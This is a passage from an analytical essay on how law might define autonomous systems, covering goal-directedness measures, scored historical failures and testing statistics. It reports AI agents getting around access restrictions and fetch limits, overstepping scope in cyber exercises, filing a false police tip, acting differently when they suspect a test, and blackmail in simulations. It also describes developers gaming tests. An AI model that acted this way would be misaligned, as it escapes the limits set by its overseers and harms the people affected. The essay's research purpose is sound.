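
The case for a goal-based test is much stronger if the test covers systems that choose how to reach their goals. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon. The cheapest ordinary fare is 320 euros, but the airline also sells a student fare for 280. The agent ticks a box to confirm that the customer is a student and books that fare. The ticket meets every condition in the request, but the customer may find out at the gate that it isn't valid.

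Nobody programmed this step or thought to forbid it. An agent with a fixed seed could tick the box on every run, so the step need not involve chance. A less capable agent would have reported that it couldn't find a flight for under 300 euros.

The developer can't solve the problem by listing bad plans in advance. If the agent can take any of ten actions at each of eight steps, there are 100 million possible sequences. If the developer forbids one, the agent can find another that works equally well.

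*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) argues that researchers should anticipate the harms of such systems because companies and armed forces have strong incentives to keep building them. The paper treats agency in machine-learning systems as a matter of degree. It also argues that people remain responsible for preventing harm even when a system has agency, so a lender or airline couldn't excuse itself by blaming its software.

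Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts Claude's unintended actions into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

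In the cases involving gated data and shortened links, Claude met a restriction and found a way around it instead of stopping, as in the student fare example. The form cases fit this pattern less well, since Claude needed no ingenuity to submit a form it should have left alone. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, although some involved US government websites. It has still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

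Chance still affects when such behaviour appears. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, so an inspector who watched a single run would probably have seen nothing wrong. But making the model's output repeatable would only have determined which runs went out of scope, without removing the model's ability to find out-of-scope actions.

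A system can also do harm without changing its goal. After reviewing an earlier set of cybersecurity incidents in September 2026, Anthropic called its models' actions misaligned but found that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". A law based on the ISO wording would not have covered these incidents.

### How to score the pursuit of a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals if doing so helps us predict what it does, and it measures how much doing so helps.

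Suppose a program chooses between two flights on a list, and the cheaper one is equally likely to be first or second. An inspector suspects that the program's goal is to save money. To test this, the inspector needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how well it serves the suspected goal. Here the cheaper flight gets 1 and the more expensive one gets 0.

The utility function then has to produce a prediction. Since a system can pursue a goal well or badly, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could achieve, and assume that at each level its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, this gives option a the predicted probability

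q(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / sum_b exp(β × U(b))

where U is the utility, the sum runs over all the options b, and β measures how strongly the goal governs the choice. The formula is the one that language models use to pick tokens, with β in place of 1/T. At β = 0 each flight has a probability of 0.5. At β = 1.39 the cheaper flight has a probability of 0.8, and as β grows further the probability approaches 1. A negative β describes a program that favours the dearer flight.

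The baseline is an observer who knows nothing about the goal and gives each of the n options the same probability, 1/n. The score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln q(a) − ln(1/n)]

where the average is over the choices the program actually makes. In other words, the inspector finds the value of β that best predicts the program's behaviour, and measures how much better it predicts than guessing evenly.

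A program that tosses a coin picks the cheaper flight half the time. If the inspector tries β = 1.39, the average is

0.5 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.22

so assuming a wish to save money makes the predictions worse than even guessing. The best the inspector can do is set β to zero, which gives

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5) = 0

For a program that picks the cheaper flight 80% of the time, β = 1.39 fits best, and the score is

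0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

| How the program chooses | Picks the cheaper flight | MEG for saving money |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 |
| Usually takes the cheaper flight | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always takes the cheaper flight | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always takes the dearer flight | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always takes the first flight listed | 50% | 0 |

The output test would classify the coin-tossing program as autonomous and the one that always saves money as automated. MEG ranks the money-saving program above the coin-tossing one. Similarly, the entropy measure of Bertschinger and colleagues gave a freshly tossed coin the lowest possible score.

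MacDermott and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where a program tries to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. The more often the program moved at random, the lower it scored. They also enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and scored programs that behaved as well as possible. The score for reaching the target fell because more ways of moving succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the program was aiming for the target.

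### Whether a language model is trying

When a language model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or may have it but not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities. Suppose separate exercises suggest that an agent could find the cheapest fare in 90 of 100 searches, but it does so in only 60 when arranging a whole trip. The shortfall counts against its goal-directedness. The paper tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

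This definition is useful to researchers but awkward for regulators. A weak agent that does its best counts as more goal-directed than a strong one that gives up early, even though the strong one may be able to do far more damage.

A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), altered an agent's environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with intermediate goals. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The study also examined the model's internal activity before and after reasoning for information about the goal. Such evidence could help an inspector tell whether an agent that failed was pursuing the goal at all.

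*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether either approach can work, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It identifies conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition. It also argues that looking inside a model doesn't avoid the difficulty, because researchers would be searching for objectives they haven't specified.

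### One machine, several scores

A program's score depends heavily on which goals the inspector considers. The flight-choosing program that always takes the first flight listed scores zero for saving money, but would score 0.69 if the inspector tested for a preference for the top of the list. If the inspector allows any goal, including goals about a system's own outputs, every deterministic program gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against scoring a language model by the text it produces.

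The score also depends on how the inspector describes the choice. Suppose a slot machine pays out on 10% of presses. If the inspector treats each press as a choice between paying and not paying, the machine scores 0.37, because assuming that it aims to keep the player's money predicts the results fairly well. That is nearly twice the score of the program that usually takes the cheaper flight. But if the machine has 1,000 equally likely combinations of symbols, of which 100 pay out, the inspector could instead treat each combination as a separate option. The same machine would then score zero, because it chooses evenly among them.

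Scores also add up over successive decisions, which is a problem for any legal threshold. A thermostat that decides every minute whether to heat a room, with only one right answer each time, could score nearly 1,000 in a day, whereas the program that always takes the cheaper flight scores 0.69 for a single booking.

The evasion that defeats the output test does not work against MEG. Copies A and B of the booking agent have different seeds but pick good flights equally often, so they would get the same score for saving money. But a developer could still lower the score by making the program deliberately choose the more expensive flight one time in 20. This would reduce the score from 0.69 to 0.49, a fall of nearly 30%, with only a small loss of usefulness.

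MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and caution that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a lack of goals. Calculating the score requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may be impossible for a large system in the real world. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations. These weaknesses are tolerable in a research tool, but they rule out a statute that sets duties according to whether a score exceeds a threshold.

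### Mines and route planners

Even a perfect measure of goal-directedness would miss many harmful machines. A landmine doesn't look for a way to reach anyone. The algorithm that set British school grades in 2020 only had to turn data into grades, so it had no need to search for a plan. Similarly, the bidt glossary says that the kind of programming used in a weapon probably matters little to the relatives of someone the weapon killed.

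The test would also cover many harmless machines. A car's route planner and a chess program compose and compare courses of action, so both fit the Defense Science Board's definition. Neither can do much harm as long as the planner only displays directions and the chess program only moves pieces on a screen.

Supporters can reply that goal pursuit was never meant to be the only test, and that a regulator should also consider what a system has permission to do. That rule is sensible and close to what Schuett recommended for AI in general. Few duties would apply to a route planner until someone connected it to the steering. But the regulator would then rely heavily on permissions to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

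### Blocking the obvious route

An inspector doesn't need a general theory of goals to test whether a particular agent looks for ways around obstacles. The agent's tools and permissions are a good place to start, since they limit the workarounds it can find. An agent that can open accounts, run code or make payments has many more ways to cause trouble than one that can only search.

The inspector can then give the booking agent the Lisbon task on a recorded copy of the airline websites, and change the circumstances:

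- Change the fares and the order of the list, to see whether the agent still finds a suitable flight.
- Take the airline's own site offline but let an authorised travel site sell the same ticket. A fixed script will stop, while an agent that can choose means may find the other seller.
- Leave the student fare as the only one under 300 euros. The agent should report that it can't complete the task, or ask the customer what to do.

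An agent that finds the other seller but refuses the student fare can pursue a goal within its limits. An agent that books the student fare has shown the behaviour that worries regulators, whatever its goal-directedness score. Each version of the test needs many runs, because an agent whose outputs are partly random may take the forbidden route only occasionally.

Models may also behave differently if they take the task to be a test. In its September review, Anthropic altered the record of one incident to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The model recognised that real harm had become more likely but kept attacking. An inspector could run a similar check by making some versions of the booking task look like a test and others like a real customer's request.

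These tests take longer than comparing two outputs. A developer could also train an agent to refuse student fares and nothing else, so the inspector would have to keep inventing new obstacles. Still, a developer whose agent reliably stops at unfamiliar restrictions has removed much of the danger, and a regulator wants evading the test to require that.

### The four systems and their goals

| System | How it reaches its output | Under the Defense Science Board's definition | Under the ISO wording |
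|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Moves to the next number in a fixed sequence | Automated | Not autonomous |
| Air-defence gun | Applies fixed firing limits to each track | Automated | Not autonomous |
| Credit-scoring model | Calculates a score from the application | Automated, although the Board's own examples are looser | Not autonomous |
| Travel-booking agent | Searches for a trip and may set subgoals | Autonomous | Probably not autonomous |

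The Board's definition gives the booking agent the same label as the output test does, but for a better reason. Fixing the seed would not change that label under the Board's definition, because the agent would still compose and compare plans.

The gun is harder to classify. Its designers wrote all its rules, so it doesn't compose courses of action. But if it fires at every missile that threatens the ship and at nothing else, the goal of protecting the ship predicts its behaviour extremely well, and it could get a high MEG score. The gun is automated under the definition used by the Pentagon's advisory Board but autonomous under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which defines autonomy by who chooses the target.

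## Which test would have caught recorded failures

The four properties give different answers for the air-defence gun, and arguing over definitions won't settle which is the right test. Past failures give some evidence, because official inquiries have worked out in detail how several harmful systems behaved and what the people around them did.

### The scoring method

A scope test catches any system that has the chosen property. Even a test for an irrelevant property, such as being housed in a grey box, would catch some dangerous systems. For each recorded failure, we therefore ask whether the system had the property and whether removing that property alone would probably have prevented the harm.

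- Variable output: would an identical rerun, with the same input and internal state, have done the same thing? If so, chance didn't cause the harm.
- Lack of human involvement: did the harmful step take effect without anyone approving it? Removing this property means adding an attentive person who has the time, information and authority to refuse.
- Learning in use: had the system changed because of what it met after release? Removing this means keeping the released version.
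- Pursuit of goals: did the system compose and choose among courses of action, as the Defense Science Board's definition requires? Removing this means giving it a fixed script.

A property scores "absent", "present" or "decisive". It is decisive if removing it would probably have prevented the harm. The rerun question favors the output test, which gets some credit if a rerun might have gone better, even though fixing the seed could have locked in the bad result.

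### Fixed rules that repeated a mistake

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. Indonesia's transport safety committee found that the sensor on the first aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS moved the tailplane for up to about ten seconds, stopped when the pilots countered it, and started again five seconds later. The captain countered it more than 20 times.

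The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft flew with the same sensor fault and MCAS responded in the same way, but that crew switched off the motor that moves the tailplane and landed safely. The second flight was close to a rerun of the first, and the software did the same thing on both, so the crash scores "absent" for variable output.

Nobody approved MCAS's nose-down commands, and a crew asked to confirm one during a climb would almost certainly have refused, so the lack of human involvement was decisive. Boeing could also have changed other parts of the design, though. The redesigned MCAS still acts without approval, but it compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each high reading.

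Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to look for overpaid benefits. It divided people's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what they earned in each one. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stops working and claims benefits. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the student seems to have failed to report A$13,000 in earnings while on benefits. The calculation would produce the same false debt every time it was run on the same records.

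Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in 2023. Staff had previously investigated income mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme dropped most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debts. Restoring those investigations would have prevented much of the harm, but only if staff could reject the income averages that officials had chosen to use.

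In the summer of 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function, which the new system switched on by accident. It kept sending orders to the market because it did not register that they had already been filled. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight made over four million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

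The output test partly succeeds on Knight. An inspector who sent identical orders to the whole system would have seen seven servers behave properly and one flood the market. If the system assigned orders to servers at random, five test orders would have missed the faulty server about half the time, since (7/8)^5 is 0.51. But repeating an order on the eighth server would have produced the same fault each time. The variation came from the choice of server, which counts as part of the internal state, so whether the test would have caught the failure depends on whether the law requires inspectors to hold that state fixed.

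No trader approved the individual orders. A trader who had to approve each one would have stopped them quickly, so the lack of approval scores "decisive", but manual approval would also have ended Knight's high-speed trading business. The regulator instead faulted Knight for lacking automatic limits that could have blocked the orders. Staff also had a chance to act before the market opened, when the system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody followed them up.

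### When people approved the harmful step

In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the battery had received no identification signal from the Tornado. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

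Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons, that an officer ordered the launchers made ready while the battery was in automatic mode, and that the system fired without a further command.

No one approved the second shootdown. In the first, a crew member formally approved firing at the Tornado but relied on the machine's label. A 2005 Defense Science Board report found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. Neither incident gives much support to the output test, because the Patriot applied fixed criteria and would probably have produced the same classification if rerun with the same radar data.

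The Dutch childcare benefits scandal raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications officials would examine. The model was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, and it raised the risk scores of applicants who did not have Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged a file. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay whole allowances over small errors. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice".

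A formal test of human involvement would have missed the model because officials made the decisions. A stricter test might have caught it, because people who don't know why a file looks suspicious can't judge the suspicion properly. But removing the model would have left much of the injustice in place. Officials and courts made the rule that a small error could cost a family its whole allowance, and the authority also pursued families the model had not selected.

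Whether the model learned in use is disputed. Amnesty calls it self-learning, which could mean that it learned before release or kept learning from later reviews. Continued learning could have made the bias worse. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 50 faulty applications, and officials check 600 files at random in one group and 200 in the other. They would find about 30 faults in the first and 10 in the second. A model that learned from those totals without accounting for how many files officials had checked would treat the first group as three times as risky. Freezing the model would have prevented this, but the original version could still have discriminated by nationality.

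### Cars in Tempe and on California's freeways

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and after each switch it predicted her path without using her earlier movements. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent false alarms then delayed hard braking by a second.

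The input changed as the car moved closer, so the changing classifications don't show that the system was nondeterministic. The design errors the board identified don't depend on chance, so an identical rerun would probably have ended the same way.

A safety operator sat behind the wheel and could have braked, but was looking at a phone. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's weak safety culture. The car was driving without anyone approving its actions, and an attentive person would probably have prevented the death, so the property scores "decisive". A statutory test based only on whether someone was in the driver's seat would have given the opposite result.

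The car also planned its path, so it was pursuing a goal. A vehicle that followed a fixed route but had the same faulty recognition would still have hit her.

Three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's freeway permit six days later. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes Waymo cars repeatedly entering work zones and a widely shared video of one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The restriction will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

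That three cars entered the same closure suggests a shared fault, such as a missing map update, more than three separate chance errors. If 20 cars had reached the closure and each had an independent 1% chance of entering it, three or more would have entered only about once in 1,000 closures. But it isn't clear how many cars reached the closure and avoided it, or whether a replay would repeat the error, so the result for variable output is "unknown".

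A competent driver would probably have obeyed the closure, so the lack of human involvement is decisive. It is harder to judge whether the cars were pursuing a goal. A car that tries to get around a police blockade may be looking for a way to reach its goal, as the booking agent was when it found the student fare, but the cars that entered the work zone may simply have failed to recognise the closure.

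### The false tip in Philadelphia

The best modern candidate for a failure that the output test would have caught is the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of those pages was on a police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later.

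Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account in more detail. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote in the tip that it recalled someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer.

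The procedure picked that page at random, and the model probably also drew its words at random, as models usually do. No published rerun appears to show how often Haiku would send a tip from the same page.

Reruns of other Claude models suggest that a model might often act differently from how it did in the recorded run. In one of the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, a research model stopped its attack after detecting that it had reached real systems. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. The company concluded that the model may have stopped the first time by luck. This strongly supports the case made by advocates of the output test, because one run of such a model can fail to show what it would usually do.

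But the choice of model can matter more than the random draw. In a simulated version of another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found out-of-scope actions in ten of 122 runs across seven models. Nine of the ten were the Mythos 5 runs described earlier, which gives that model a rate of 21%, against about 1% for the other six together. The runs may not all have used the same setup, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, the models misbehaved at different rates, although all of them could vary their output.

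Two other properties were probably decisive in Philadelphia. The model could submit the tip without human approval, and it could write the text itself. Anyone asked to approve the tip would have seen that a computer program had witnessed nothing. A fixed script that only entered approved text in approved forms could not have made up a sighting. A fixed seed would not have made the model any less likely to invent one.

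### Faults that testers could not reproduce

An older case supports the output test better. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 investigation. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, one part of the software did not register it, and the machine could fire a powerful beam without the equipment that should have spread it out.

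The manufacturer's engineers tested the machine after the first accident in Tyler and could not reproduce the fault. The clinic started using it again, and four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose. The clinic's physicist and the operator then found the cause by practising the correction until they could type it fast enough to trigger the fault.

To the engineers, the same prescription had produced different results, as the output test describes. If a rule had required the machine to stay out of use until someone explained the difference, the second patient would have escaped the overdose. Under the stricter definition, though, the timing of the keystrokes is part of the input, and pressing the same keys at the same moments would probably have produced the same overdose.

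A short inspection would probably have missed another fault in the same machine. The software kept a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass through a setup routine, and on those passes it skipped a safety check. If an operator pressed the "set" button at a random moment while the machine was wrongly positioned, the chance of triggering the fault was 1 in 256. A tester would have needed about 766 such presses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

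The power failure that hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003 also involved a timing fault. An alarm program in an Ohio control room stopped working without warning, so the operators did not know that power lines were failing. The fault occurred only when two parts of the program wrote to the same data within milliseconds of each other, and the supplier, GE, took weeks to find it. A GE manager said the software had run for over three million hours without the fault appearing. The alarm failure was one of several causes, and trees had also been allowed to grow into the lines, but a working alarm would have given the operators time to respond.

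In 1991 an earlier Patriot failed because its clock became less accurate the longer it ran. Its software measured time in tenths of a second and lost about 0.000000095 seconds on each one. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, enough for the radar to look in the wrong place for a fast missile. A missile it failed to stop killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Restarting the system corrected the clock, so an inspector who restarted it before every test would never have found the fault.

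In all three cases, someone who compared repeated runs under different conditions might have found a lethal defect, so the output test is useful for finding unreliable machines. It works less well as a test of autonomy. The Therac-25 treated patients only when an operator told it to, and the alarm program only displayed warnings. Only the Patriot could plausibly count as autonomous, for reasons unrelated to its clock.

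### The scores

| Case | Variable output | No human approval | Learning in use | Pursuit of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Absent | Decisive | Absent | Absent |
| Patriot, 2003 | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Absent |
| Knight Capital | Disputed | Decisive | Absent | Absent |
| Robodebt | Absent | Decisive | Absent | Absent |
| Dutch benefits model | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Absent |
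| Uber, Tempe | Probably absent | Decisive | Absent | Present |
| Waymo, 2026 | Unknown | Decisive | Unknown | Present, perhaps decisive |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Probably present, effect unknown | Decisive | Absent | Decisive |
| Therac-25 | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The test of human involvement does much better than the output test, and it stays ahead however the disputed cells are decided. If every disputed cell in the first column counted for the output test, and every one in the second counted against the test of human involvement, the output test would catch four of the nine systems (Knight's, Waymo's, Haiku and the Therac-25) and the test of human involvement would catch six.

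A test based on human approval alone would miss the Therac-25, which killed people even though an operator approved every treatment. The output test might catch it. The operator in Tyler even pressed a key to continue after the machine displayed an error message, because such messages were common and the manual did not explain this one.

The "decisive" scores for human approval are also somewhat optimistic, since they hold only if the person is attentive and knows enough to refuse. The crew that fired at the Tornado had a misleading label and a minute to decide, the Dutch officials had no explanation to examine, and the Uber operator wasn't watching the road. Because people often trust machines too much, adding a real employee would have prevented fewer of these failures than the table indicates.

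The last column also depends on the definition. MCAS is marked "absent" because it followed a fixed rule and didn't compare possible actions. Like the air-defence gun, it might still score highly on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

### What nine chosen cases can prove

These cases are well known because they did serious harm or embarrassed someone powerful, so they aren't a random sample of failures. Investigators can also explain a fault more confidently when they can reproduce it. A failure caused by an unrepeatable random draw may be recorded as operator error or "cause unknown" and left out of tables like this one. That probably makes the output test look worse than it is.

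The systems' age further distorts the first column. Seven of the nine predate the wide use of language models, and their designers had little reason to let software choose its actions at random. Their scores therefore mostly reflect how engineers built systems at the time and are very weak evidence about whether random choice is dangerous. Haiku is the only language model in the table, and one case isn't enough to answer that question.

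A property may also be common in failures simply because it is common everywhere. The useful figure is a ratio:

(share of harmful systems with the property) / (share of harmless systems with the property)

The lack of human approval was decisive in six of the nine cases (67%). If 67% of harmless systems also act without approval, the ratio of the two shares is 1, and a regulator learns nothing about a system's risk from knowing that it acts without approval. The true share among harmless systems may be even higher, since lifts, anti-lock brakes and spam filters all act without approval. The table is better evidence for requiring human approval before dangerous steps than for using the lack of approval to decide which systems to regulate.

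### What incident databases would need to record

A larger sample would help, and several organisations collect reports of AI failures, but their records rarely allow this kind of scoring. The OECD runs a monitor that separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could. One entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), gives a machine-written summary of blackmail and cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulations, then a reason for the label. The label depends on whether anyone came to harm, so it can't be used to tell whether the model would do the same thing again.

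The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, lists who developed and deployed each system and who was harmed. Researchers at Georgetown University have graded the system's autonomy in some entries, based on how much people oversaw it. US road safety regulators ask companies that report crashes of automated cars whether the automation was on and what kind of operator was in charge. Existing records therefore cover human involvement best, though a note that an operator was present would not distinguish the inattentive operator in Tempe from a careful one.

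To score all four properties, an incident report would need to include:

- how many reruns from the saved state repeated the harm, and how many did not, with the seed and software version;
- who could have refused the harmful step, what information they had and how many seconds they had to use it;
- when the system last changed, whether it changed itself, and whether the version first released makes the same mistake;
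- whether any person had specified the harmful step, and which permissions made it possible.

A developer can easily collect some of this information by saving the right records before anything goes wrong, but it is almost impossible to recover afterwards. The reruns need particular care, because replaying an agent's actions on the live internet could send the police a second false tip.

Researchers would also need the same details for similar systems that did no harm, along with how much people used them. Without that information, they could have records of thousands of well-documented failures and still not know which property makes a system more likely to fail.

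## Repeated trials, graded profiles and rules by use

Nobody yet has the records to show which property makes a system dangerous, so some regulators and researchers have stopped looking for a single property. They grade systems on several scales or write rules for particular uses. Under either approach, a law's coverage no longer depends on whether a system's output varies, but that variation still affects how much testing the system needs.

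### How many clean runs are enough?

The car in the certification example could pass a hundred tests in a row despite failing in 1% of runs. An inspector knows that the tests went well but not the failure rate, p. If the runs are independent, the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible comes from setting the chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05. Solving for p gives approximately

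p = 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about 1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one of the runs fails, the inspector needs about 470 runs instead of 300 for the 1% limit.

Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high. A system with that rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs, and a company using it for 100,000 bookings a day could expect about 100 failures. For a weapon that must not hit the wrong target more than once in a million attacks, the formula requires three million trials without a failure. No army could stage that many realistic trials, so it would have to rely on limits on where the weapon operates and what it may fire at.

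The formula also assumes that nobody chooses which results to report. A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs in a batch. But a developer that privately tried 20 such batches would probably get at least one clean batch to show the regulator. The inspector should therefore run the tests, or at least fix the number of runs in advance.

### More repeats or more requests

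With a fixed seed, 300 runs of the same request to the travel-booking agent amount to one run. An engineer can replay a known fault, but the replays provide no evidence about requests that nobody has tried.

With fresh seeds, the 300 runs are informative, but only about that one request. To estimate how often the agent fails customers, the inspector needs a sample of real customer requests.

Data from a test of small coding agents show how much this matters. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of one agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time and solved ten every time, so repeats changed the result on only 35. About two-thirds of the variation in results came from differences between tasks. If ρ is that share and k is the number of runs per task, n runs tell an inspector as much about new tasks as

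n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

runs that each use a different task. In one session the agent made 512 runs, four per task, which by this formula were worth only about 170. An inspector who can afford 512 runs and wants to know the overall failure rate should use 512 different tasks.

Repeated trials are still worth running where a single failure would be serious. Running each of the 128 tasks once would not have shown which 35 could succeed on one run and fail on another.

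### What counts as consistent

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question.

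Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also left out tasks with several steps, where an agent's early mistakes can affect later steps.

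With a fixed seed, only the variants would test anything, since a deterministic model can get one wording right and another wrong.

Regulators will need to decide which of these changes a system has to withstand. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't define "consistently". *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which studies how models choose between gambles, usefully distinguishes "stability" from "consistency". It tests stability by rewording a question or reordering the options, and consistency by making larger changes, such as altering the stakes or who receives the money.

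The wording of Article 15 suggests that a system must maintain its level of accuracy, which doesn't require identical answers. A credit-scoring model that wrongly rejects every self-employed applicant is perfectly repeatable, but it wouldn't be consistently accurate. A system whose wording varies from run to run could comply if its decisions remained accurate. The article also requires providers to state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Buyers would learn more if these included a figure for repeated tries with variants as well as one for a single try.

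Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act already classifies as high-risk for other reasons, usually how they are used. Variation in output therefore affects how a provider of such a system shows compliance.

### Grading an agent on four scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity rises as an agent breaks a task into more subgoals and has to balance them. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle.

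They scored four systems, including AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The last two rows of the table apply their scales to two of the example systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Travel-booking agent | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
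| Air-defence gun | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The booking agent gets 4 for autonomy because it can complete a normal booking alone, including the payment. If it had to ask before paying, it would drop to 3, the level for systems that need a person's input on critical decisions. It gets 3 for goal complexity because it divides a trip into fairly simple subgoals, and 2 for generality because it handles a set of closely related tasks.

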